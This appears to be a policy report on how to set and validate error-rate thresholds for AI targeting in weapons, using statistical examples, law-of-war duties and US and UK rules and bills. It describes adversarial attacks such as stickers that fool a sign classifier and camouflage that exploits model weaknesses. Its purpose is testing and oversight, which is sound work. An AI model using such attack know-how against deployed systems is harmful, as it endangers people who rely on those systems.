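Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The model flags 95 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of everything else, so it flags 95 targets and 99 other objects. It classifies 99 per cent of the objects correctly, but about half of those it flags are not targets. If only ten of the 10,000 objects are targets, the same model flags nine or ten of them and about 100 other objects.

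| | 100 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Share of flagged objects that are not targets | 51% | 91% |
| Accuracy of a model that never flags anything | 99% | 99.9% |

The last row shows that accuracy is a poor measure here, since a model that flags nothing scores at least as well as one that finds nearly every target.

For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 other objects when there are 100 targets, and one in 10,000 when there are ten. The threshold for false identifications must therefore be about ten times stricter when targets are ten times rarer. If an army tests a model on a training range full of tanks and then uses it to search a province with very few, a much larger share of the flags will be wrong than the test suggested.

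Confidence scores can mislead when targets are rarer in the search area than in the data used to calibrate the model. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on pictures, half of which show tanks, and it gives a new object a 95 per cent chance of being a tank. If only one object in 100 in the search area is a tank, the true chance is about 16 per cent. In that area, a rule allowing attacks only above 95 per cent confidence could permit attacks that would probably be mistakes.

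### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one, but it sets no numerical threshold. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes.

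States disagree about how certain the attacker must be. Britain's military manual gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number, 50 per cent. In the example with 100 targets, 49 per cent of the model's flags are correct, so a flag on its own would narrowly fail Norway's standard.

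Sari calls the search for a fixed legal threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage of an attack and the risk of misidentification. A commander might reasonably act on weaker evidence against a launcher that seems about to fire at a city than against a parked lorry. A military can still set a fixed engineering threshold as a minimum for each approved use, and let commanders demand more certainty when they need it.

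The duty also applies to the specific object under attack. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. If a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can make that final check before launch, so Sari concludes that the weapon has to make it. The Red Cross, by contrast, says that people must make the legal assessments by the time they activate the weapon. Sari replies that no autonomous weapon could satisfy this requirement, although the Red Cross itself does not claim that all such weapons are illegal. The Red Cross could answer that someone who sends a weapon into an area containing only warships has in effect verified every target in advance. That answer works for open sea but not for a road that army and civilian lorries share.

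If the weapon makes the final check, its error rate helps determine whether the attack complies with the law. Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses learned target recognition. The Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile radar signal, the same feature that defines the target. A SPICE-250 would use features learned from examples, which are only proxies for what makes an object a lawful target. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a target, but if a bomb like this searched for artillery by itself, it would need limits on false identifications and on how often it loses one vehicle and follows another.

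The law also treats doubt about a target as a reason not to attack. In Sari's view, a machine can follow this rule by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level. That works only if the confidence score is calibrated for the place where the weapon is searching.

Sari would allow a machine to carry out all four parts of the duty if it verifies targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. However, if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires them to take part, other things being equal. Under this reading, a system that meets its threshold may still need a person's help whenever there is time for it.

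### Published thresholds

No government appears to have published a numerical error rate that an AI targeting system must meet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI. Sari concluded in a 2026 paper that substantial work remains to turn principles into "concrete standards and performance requirements". The June 2026 draft from the United Nations talks did not define "adequately" reliable.

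Contracts and classified test plans very likely contain unpublished numerical thresholds. Militaries also set numerical limits for related purposes. NATO's target selection standards specify how accurately and how recently a sensor must have located a target. American commanders fighting Islamic State had a "noncombatant cutoff value", a ceiling on the number of civilians they expected a strike to harm, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Publishing a threshold is risky because an enemy who knows that a drone holds fire below a certain confidence can design camouflage to keep the drone below that level. A government could reduce this risk by publishing the measures and the method for setting the levels while keeping the exact values secret.

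### A fixed maximum

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose one number for everyone, such as at most one false identification per 10,000 civilian vehicles. A precise rule like this is easy to apply consistently, and developers know from the start what to aim for.

The strictest possible threshold is zero. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired American general, on the air campaign in Syria in 2015. Planners told Deptula that they could not attack some targets without "100 percent certainty of zero collateral damage", and that approval for a strike could take more than 45 days. A delay that long may be acceptable for a headquarters building but would rule out almost any moving target. Also, no amount of testing can establish an error rate of exactly zero.

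A single maximum error rate for all uses will be too strict for some or too lax for others. One mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles might be tolerable over an empty desert but not over a city. Setting a separate maximum for each approved use solves much of this problem, but officials then need a way to choose each one.

### At least as good as trained people

Another approach is to require a system to make no more mistakes than trained people doing the same job. This is appealing because it seems odd to forbid a machine that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces. CNA recommends comparing the rates of unintended engagements by autonomous and other weapons, and suggests that using an autonomous weapon with a lower rate might even count as one of the precautions the law requires.

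People make many mistakes. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw what looked like men with a weapon digging on a ridge near a position from which they had been attacked. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and a strike killed one and wounded four. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

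These figures show that human judgment is fallible, but they do not give the error rate needed for a human baseline. "Half of all casualties" is a share of the harm, and it would be the same whether a force misidentified ten targets in 100 strikes or ten in 100,000, as long as other causes did equal harm.

CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which draws on about 2,000 incidents, defines a more useful rate, the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes. This rate doesn't measure identification errors alone, because it also includes collateral damage, in which a strike on a lawful target harms civilians nearby. CNA also warns that the rate depends on the surroundings, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a force is performing worse.

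Estimates of how often air strikes kill civilians differ widely. In an interview with Democracy Now! (2017), Khan said the American-led coalition admitted killing civilians in 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or 0.6 per cent. Khan and a colleague had investigated 103 strikes on the ground and found that one in five had killed civilians, a rate 31 times as high. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap in a sample of 103, but the places they visited may not have been typical. A machine that wrongly killed civilians in 5 per cent of its strikes would be far worse than people by the first figure and much better by the second.

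Estimates of how often misidentification causes civilian deaths also vary. The Pentagon attributed only 4 per cent of cases of civilian deaths to it in its records, according to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders*, whereas it accounted for nearly a third of the deaths at the sites the Times visited. Counting deaths gives more weight to the worst incidents than counting cases does, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

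Military records probably undercount human errors. Officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the 1,311 assessments the Times obtained. They often dismissed reports because aerial video showed no bodies in the rubble, even when the video was too short to tell. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that someone who judged the risk to be low before a strike has little reason to look for evidence of harm afterwards.

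It is also unclear which people should be the baseline. CNA reports that American drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. People made the decisions in both cases, and the drones had excellent cameras. CNA attributes the difference partly to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video reported that children were present, but the drone's crew did not tell the ground forces, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties. Human performance can also improve. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their procedures, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year, so a machine that matched the old baseline could be worse than the people it replaced.

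The historical data therefore do not support any particular number as a human baseline. A military could get a usable one by giving trained crews and a model the same recordings and time limits, in cases where the testers know the right answers. The test would have to include more than pictures. CNA distinguishes mistakes about what someone looks like or is doing from "misassociation", in which a force has correct information about a real target but attaches it to the wrong person. An image recognition test would not detect misassociation, which is probably the more important kind of mistake for a database that recommends people as targets.

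### A limit on expected harm

A threshold can instead start from the total harm that a military is willing to risk. Officials set a limit for all uses of a system over a year and work backwards to the error rate, extending the earlier arithmetic for one tank-hunting flight to many:

expected wrongful strikes = flights × civilian vehicles passed per flight × chance of mistaking each one

If the limit is two wrongful strikes a year and each flight passes 50 civilian vehicles, as in the desert example, a drone that makes 100 flights a year can mistake at most one vehicle in 2,500 for a target. At 10,000 flights a year, the allowed error rate falls to one in 250,000.

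A threshold set at the human error rate does not become stricter as use grows. If human crews carry out 1,000 strikes a year and 2 per cent are wrongful, there are 20 wrongful strikes. A drone with a 1 per cent error rate would meet that threshold, but if it is so cheap that the military carries out 5,000 strikes a year, 50 will be wrongful. The extra strikes might shorten the war, but somebody should have to defend that claim, and comparing error rates does not require them to.

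Counting harm also lets evaluators weigh different errors against each other. If a Phalanx misses a missile, many sailors may die, whereas a false alarm over an empty sea may only waste ammunition. Its threshold should therefore be stricter for missed targets than for false alarms. A drone searching a town for tanks would usually need the opposite.

The calculation depends on forecasts, and commanders may fly more than they planned, or over busier roads. Estimates of civilian harm are also less scientific than they look. Defense Daily quotes a 2018 study that found the American military's formal process for estimating collateral damage "has never been calibrated with real world data". Most of the civilian harm that CNA examined came from things nobody had anticipated. In more than half of the cases in the Times's records that the American military accepted as credible, one or two civilians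 entered the target area when the weapon was already on its way and died.

Despite these problems, a limit on expected harm seems the best starting point, because it is the only one of these methods that accounts for where and how often a military uses a system. Officials could revise the forecast as flights and incidents accumulate, and require a lower error rate or fewer flights if it proves too optimistic. They could also add a fair comparison with trained people as a condition, so that a military could not replace a good crew with a worse machine merely because total harm would stay below the limit.

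### Judgments without an error rate

Testers can measure an error rate only when there is a correct answer. There is one for whether a vehicle is a tank, but there may not be one for other decisions in an attack. For example, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two experienced commanders could agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether the harm is excessive. Testers could measure how often a machine agrees with a panel of lawyers, but a high score would show only that the machine reproduces the panel's judgments.

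Sari sees three ways for an autonomous weapon to deal with proportionality. It can send its sensor data to a person who decides, which takes time and a working radio link. It can judge proportionality itself, which nearly everyone agrees is beyond current AI. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful. A performance threshold fits the third option best, because testers can measure how often the weapon detects civilians who are present. A weapon that does this would still have trouble avoiding all damage to civilian property, since almost any target on land may have some nearby.

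Tests can only partly measure how well a model recognises surrender. They can show how often it recognises raised hands or a white flag, but they cannot establish what a wounded soldier crawling towards a rifle intends to do. Staged examples may also look very different from frightened people in smoke or darkness.

Low error rates also don't protect against deliberate harmful decisions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that some of the most shocking harms involving AI in current wars were "meticulously planned and executed by humans in the loop", while the AI did exactly what they asked. If a commander accepts many civilian deaths for each junior fighter targeted, a perfectly accurate targeting system will carry out that policy efficiently. Conroy suggests including factors from the laws of war in test scenarios, which would help show whether people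 can use a system lawfully, but not whether they will.

### Enemies who look for mistakes

A measured error rate applies to the conditions of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Suppose a model mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a missile launcher because of a certain kind of roof rack. An enemy that discovers this could fit the rack to hundreds of buses, either to waste the attacker's munitions or to provoke an attack on civilians that it can publicise. The error rate from the test would then be almost useless for predicting errors in the next attack.

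CNA draws a similar lesson from early self-driving cars. One 2015 study found that they were never at fault in a crash but were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in one, because they followed the rules without anticipating other people's bad driving. An enemy, unlike a careless driver, would be causing mistakes deliberately.

Thresholds are still useful against an enemy that adapts, but each one needs an expiry date and a list of the tricks that testers tried. For example, approval might lapse after three months, or as soon as units report a new kind of camouflage. Testers could set a limit for the worst result that a hostile team can produce in a fixed time, as well as for the average result.

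### One fault in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas soldiers make mistakes for different reasons from one another. Suppose 1,000 drones each meet one ambulance a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking it. If the errors are independent, the drones will attack about ten ambulances a day and rarely more than 20. Suppose instead that the drones attack every ambulance they meet in fresh snow, which falls on 1 per cent of days, and no others. The average is still ten a day, but the drones attack all 1,000 ambulances on a snowy day.

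A threshold for the average error rate treats two fleets with the same rate as equally safe, even if one fleet's errors are spread out over time and the other's happen all at once. The second fleet is far more dangerous because a disaster could be over before anyone had time to respond. Human errors can cluster too, as when several units rely on the same false intelligence report, but a thousand separate crews are unlikely to misidentify an ambulance on the same morning.

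Redundant checks help less when they share a weakness. If two independent checks each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in 100, but two copies of the same model that fail on the same pictures still miss one in ten. A useful second check would have to rely on something different, such as a heat sensor or a person with another source of information.

Militaries could therefore limit the harm one shared fault can do. They might install a new software version on 20 drones before installing it on 1,000, or automatically ground every drone with that version after two similar mistakes. Grounding the fleet would be a serious disadvantage in the middle of a battle, and commanders would be tempted to override it. Automatic grounding also depends on somebody recognising the mistakes quickly, which is difficult if the drones destroy themselves and nobody can reach the site.

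### A pass mark as a licence

A threshold may also change how a military behaves, because once a system passes, its supporters can argue that people are no longer necessary, even if the test covered only a small part of their work. For example, an operator watching for tanks may also notice a funeral procession, a broken camera or an order that makes no sense.

Better technology does not automatically make civilians safer. Lawrence Lewis, who worked on CNA's studies of civilian harm, told the Times in the article reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes that the American military had used precise missiles for attacks it might not have made before, such as strikes in city streets. A military could similarly respond to a lower error rate by sending drones into places it used to avoid.

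Officials can guard against this by setting a threshold for the whole arrangement, including the people, places and number of flights. Removing the operator would then require a new test without one. Improving the other parts of the arrangement could matter as much as improving the recognition model. A drone with an excellent recognition score could still attack the right type of vehicle in the wrong village if someone sent it there. CNA (2024) identifies four kinds of failure behind civilian harm: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, biased or false assumptions, and failure to consider ways of reducing harm.

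## Validation standards

A threshold is useful only if somebody can show that a system meets it. Validation provides evidence of this for the conditions in which a military will use the system. To validate an error rate, testers mostly have to run trials, count the failures and calculate how high the true rate could still be.

### How many trials a claim needs

A clean record does not prove that a system never fails. If a drone fails in 1 per cent of trials, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. So after 300 clean trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. In general, after n clean trials:

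highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Showing that a system misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 10,000 would take 30,000 civilian vehicles in each type of terrain, all identified correctly. For the drone that makes 10,000 flights a year, the limit of one error in 250,000 would take 750,000 error-free trials.

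If the system fails during the test, testers need more trials to support the same claim:

| Failures during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 39% |

The last column shows how often good systems would fail these tests. A drone with half the allowed failure rate would still fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. Longer tests that allow a few failures are fairer but cost more.

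A contractor might also repeat the test and report only the best result. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes the 299-trial test 5 per cent of the time, but its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40 per cent. A validation standard should therefore require a record of every attempt.

Trials also have to be independent. A model that misidentifies a lorry in one frame of video will probably misidentify it in the next, so 3,000 frames showing only 100 vehicles count as closer to 100 trials than 3,000. If the model makes no errors on them, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

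For some systems, even 300 good trials are hard to get. Each realistic test of a Phalanx uses up a target that flies like a missile. To test the database that recommends people as targets, officials need hundreds of people they can identify as fighters or civilians from sources the software did not use. An army may be most certain about the status of people it has captured, but they may not resemble the people it is still looking for.

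### Conditions that the test left out

The calculation holds only if the test has the same mix of conditions as real use. Shaya's radar network did far worse in new scenes than on familiar ground, and adding more pictures of sandstone to the test would not have revealed this.

Even a representative test can miss a weakness in rare conditions. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 30 of them in snow because it snows on 1 per cent of days. The highest plausible failure rate is 0.1 per cent overall but about 10 per cent in snow. The snow figure is the relevant one if the army launches a winter offensive.

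Testers can require enough trials in each condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five types of terrain, four types of weather and three kinds of camouflage make 60 combinations. At 300 trials each, testers would need 18,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each combination, and the results would not cover a fourth kind of camouflage.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended use. Counting failure-free trials measures reliability, but testers need other methods to assess robustness.

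Simulation lets testers run millions of trials cheaply and safely. It works best for things engineers understand well, such as flight paths, timing and lost radio links. It is less reliable for predicting how wet netting looks to a thermal camera. A million simulated trials with no failures put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator, so testers have to compare a sample of simulated results with live ones before relying on the rest. Simulation may be most useful for finding the conditions in which a system performs poorly, so that testers can run their few live trials in those conditions.

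In a **stress test**, engineers make one condition steadily worse until the system fails. They might thicken the fog until a drone starts to confuse tanks with lorries. The test shows which conditions an approval should cover and whether the system fails gradually or suddenly, but it does not give an error rate for normal use.

In **adversarial tests**, a team acting as the enemy tries to make the system fail. Random trials are a poor substitute because an enemy does not choose at random. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a recognition model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few black and white stickers on it. Thousands of randomly placed stickers might never have done that. If the team finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret, since a better team or another month might have found some. The test report should at least include how long the team worked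 and how much it knew about the model.

### Legal review of new weapons

New weapons are subject to legal review as well as testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their conclusions. Only a minority of states are known to carry out these reviews regularly.

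The United States has not joined the protocol but still reviews its weapons. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding. The armed services must also have lawyers review the purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

A lawyer can judge whether a new kind of bullet is lawful largely from what it does to a body. For a drone that recognises tanks, the lawyer also needs test results, because whether soldiers can aim it lawfully depends on how often, and where, it confuses tanks with other vehicles. It would be better for lawyers to help choose the test conditions, because those who see the results only at the end may find that nobody tested the drone near the kind of traffic it will meet.

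It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a targeting database. Using software to pick targets is arguably a new method of warfare, but a state that treats the software as an administrative tool will not review it. The article also has no test for when an update changes a weapon enough to count as new.

### Testing before and after fielding

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions, and engineers use the failures to improve the design. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions. Testers must keep the images and sites for the operational test from the engineers, because a model trained on them will score well whether or not it works elsewhere.

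The Department of Defense directive requires both kinds and sets demanding conditions for testing. Weapons must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The directive is much vaguer about how much evidence is enough. It requires "sufficient confidence", to a standard that depends on the consequences of an unintended engagement, and defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of failure to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

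Once a weapon is approved, the directive requires commanders to use it in a manner consistent with its design, testing and certification. This could be one of the directive's most powerful rules. If a drone was tested only in open country, a commander who sent it into a city would arguably be breaking Pentagon policy, even without an explicit ban on using it in cities. The case for a violation is stronger if the approval lists the tested conditions.

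Before fielding, the officials in the senior review must also verify that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. Monitoring inputs is sensible because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. For example, software can flag that 30 per cent of this week's pictures look unlike the training data, even if nobody knows how many vehicles the model has misidentified.

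Incident reports give the most direct evidence of failure, but they are hard to turn into rates. Three reports of drones diving at buses could come from 100 flights or 100,000. Units would also have to report their total flights, tedious work that commanders may neglect during a war.

### The retrained model

Learned models need retesting more often than most equipment because developers can change them quickly. The directive encourages such changes by requiring tests of weapons with AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram their "autonomy algorithms" on new data. A weapon in the senior review must demonstrate this before fielding. The requirement is reasonable because a quick correction can save lives, but each correction makes the earlier test evidence less relevant.

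Suppose three senior officials have approved a drone that attacks four models of tank in open country. In testing, it mistook none of 3,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, which met a limit of one in 1,000. Six months later, the enemy starts covering its tanks with netting, and the drone finds only 55 out of 100. The contractor adds 2,000 pictures of netted tanks and retrains the model. The new version finds 80 out of 100, but mistakes two of the same 3,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, both farm trailers under tarpaulins.

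The new version failed twice in 3,000 trials. Its measured error rate of one in 1,500 is within the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 480, so the test that justified the approval no longer shows that the drone meets the limit.

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The drone's mission, terrain and targets are the same, but it is debatable whether its algorithms and the expected countermeasures differ substantially.

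Whether retraining changes the algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means. Retraining leaves the program's structure unchanged, but it completely changes the rule that turns a picture into a label, because it may alter every number in the model. A contractor will prefer to define the algorithm as the structure, while a tester who has just watched the drone target a farm trailer will prefer to define it as the rule.

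The netting alone might require a new review, because it is a new countermeasure unless the original approval anticipated it. But this rule applies only to modified weapons. If the contractor had not changed the model, the drone could have kept missing nearly half of the tanks without any new senior review, although the duty to monitor it might have led to more tests.

The scope of the first approval is just as important. Approval of "a drone that recognises armoured vehicles" would include almost any retrained version, whereas approval of one numbered software version for use against uncovered tanks would exclude the update. Contractors and the services that buy from them therefore have good reason to ask for broad approvals.

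Small changes can also add up. If the contractor retrains the model every week, each update may be too small to look substantial. The directive compares a modified weapon with the version officials approved, not with last week's version, so 20 small changes should count together. That works only if somebody keeps the approved version and tests new ones against it.

Even when changes made after the first operational test need no senior review, the directive requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Its most specific instruction concerns new operating states, such as a new search mode, and changes to how a weapon moves between states. Retraining may involve neither, because a retrained drone can still search, track and dive in the same order but dive at different objects.

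Medical regulation offers a possible way to handle updates to AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration allows makers of medical AI to submit a plan for future changes along with the original product. The plan describes which changes the maker expects, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Updates that follow the approved plan need no new application.

A military could do the same for the drone. Every retrained version would have to pass a test on recordings that the contractor had never seen. If it met all the limits, it could go into service on a few drones first. The military would send it back for senior review if it missed a limit or involved a new type of target or new terrain. The netted-tank update would fail the test on civilian vehicles and go back for review, so no one would have to decide whether the word "substantially" applied.

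The recordings would need regular replacement, because a contractor who submits a version every week and learns its score each time will gradually find out what scores well. Recordings are still the only practical way to test every version, since testing 52 versions a year on 3,000 vehicles each would take 156,000 live encounters. Occasional live trials would show whether the recordings still resemble conditions at the front.

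### British rules and the White House's testing orders

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the ministry, so they would apply to a database that recommends people as well as to a drone. Project teams must consider ethical risks early and manage quality, safety and security throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and parts of the ministry must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee compliance.

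The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 is wider in scope than the US Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. The directive is more concrete about testing how weapons perform against an enemy and about which officials must approve them. JSP 936 is an internal rule that the ministry can change without Parliament, and it sets no general pass mark. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that JSP 936 leaves open how to validate a changing model, and the same objection applies to the directive.

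NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The Pentagon was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The president's science adviser and the national cyber director will review the methods, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate".

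Standard methods would make results easier to compare. One contractor's "95 per cent" may come from tests in a desert and another's from tests in a car park. But the NSA's main expertise is in intelligence and protecting secret networks, and the order mentions "high-security AI systems", so the methods may be better at detecting tampering with a model than at checking whether it can distinguish tanks from tractors.

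The memorandum also calls for a plan for secure computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A shared range could be especially useful to small companies that have no land to fly armed drones on. It could also cause problems if every developer tuned its models to the same hills and parked vehicles, much as Shaya's network learned the ground around its targets.

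Another clause, which bears directly on retesting, requires that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It seems intended to stop suppliers from disabling or restricting their models, but it would also prevent them from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one. People will argue over the meaning of "materially", as they will over "substantially".

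The memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can rapidly adopt the most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Agencies can follow both the testing and purchasing orders if the standard tests are quick and automatic, but if the tests take months, they will have to either miss the speed goal or skip the tests.

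According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence act that Congress enacted for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, and provides for digital "sandboxes" in which agencies can try out AI.

### The Senate committee's defence bill

The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would go further by turning much of Pentagon policy into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop its senior review by rewriting a directive. As Liang describes the bill, it would also fill in some of the detail missing from the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to:

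- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The supervision rules fit a Phalanx well, since its crew is on the same ship. They are harder to apply to a drone that attacks after losing its radio link, because nobody can take manual control of it. Read strictly, the bill would rule out such attacks. The committee probably did not intend to prohibit them, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

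Keeping records would help with retesting and investigations. For a drone with a learned model, a useful record would contain the image the model was given, the model's version number, its confidence score and the limits in force at the time, since nobody can write down the "logic" of its choice as a readable rule. Investigators could then run the same image through the same version and see whether it made the same mistake.

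The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. The bill's repository of incidents and near misses could supply the cases that a hidden test should include.

The nuclear clause is the only absolute prohibition that Liang describes, and no amount of testing would allow an exception to it. It would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. The quoted wording also doesn't clearly cover a model that only informs the president's decision.

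Another section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. If it does, validation results may become outdated. Operators who catch nine out of ten of a system's errors in a test may catch fewer after three years of rarely identifying targets themselves.

By December 2026 the bill had still not become law. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's summary of progress on the annual defence bill. On 14 July a motion to take it up in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to limit debate. After that, LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists only further attempts to bring it to the floor, the last on 27 July. The House of Representatives passed its own bill on 22 July.

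On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the House's. The House released a version the same day, but the two sides had not settled everything, according to the title of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

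The committee's short announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the June clauses survived. Incident reporting may have been more likely to survive than most, because a House Armed Services Committee draft contained its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft also contained a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The early parts of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones and an alternative testing route for certain programmes. They also include a "test and evaluation repository", but it belongs to the centre that manages the Pentagon's test facilities and may be unrelated to the incident repository that the Senate committee wanted.

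### The cut to the operational testing office

The Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, just as the Senate committee's bill would give the office more work. Congress does not have to accept the request. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half.

The office is valuable mainly because it is independent of the services that buy weapons. A service that has spent ten years and several billion dollars on a drone will find it hard to report that the drone doesn't work. An independent check is meant to repeat some of the services' own tests. Supporters of a smaller office can object to this duplication and argue that the office slows down fielding, but shrinking it would save little compared with the cost of buying a weapon that fails.

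A smaller office would particularly affect learned models. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and decides which later changes need further tests. With fewer people, it would probably concentrate on large new programmes, and the 15th update to a cheap drone might get no outside attention.

### The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway

Many AI systems reach the armed forces through the software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for frequently updated software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether those rules and related guidance give officials instructions for handling software that depends on AI.

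They invented two programmes and followed each through the planning stage. One combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the guidance worked for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the difference would point to a gap specific to AI. For each of five concerns, one of the two researchers rated the guidance explicit, partial or absent:

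| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | Standards for labels, origins and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining and new authorisation |
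| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or decision point |

Lugo and Davis found many principles for human oversight that cover accountability and the power to switch a system off. But the pathway has no fixed step that requires anyone to verify, before development proceeds, that an operator will be able to override the system in practice. A programme office could follow every purchasing rule and still not check this until the operator's screens had been built.

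The finding on updates applies to the retrained drone. Without clear triggers for new checks, a team may treat a significant change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. Because releases are not linked to their training data, that mistake would also be harder to investigate, and it might be impossible to establish which pictures had led the model to attack farm trailers.

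The study is limited to fictional programmes and to planning. A single person did the rating, and another expert might have rated some items differently. The study also examines what documents require rather than what programme offices do. In practice, a good team could fill every gap in the guidance itself, while a careless team could ignore even explicit guidance.

Lugo and Davis may even be generous in how they rate the pathway on updates. They give it credit for a White House budget office memo on buying AI, which has useful rules on monitoring and updates after a purchase. But the memo exempts national security systems, and a real targeting programme would probably be one.

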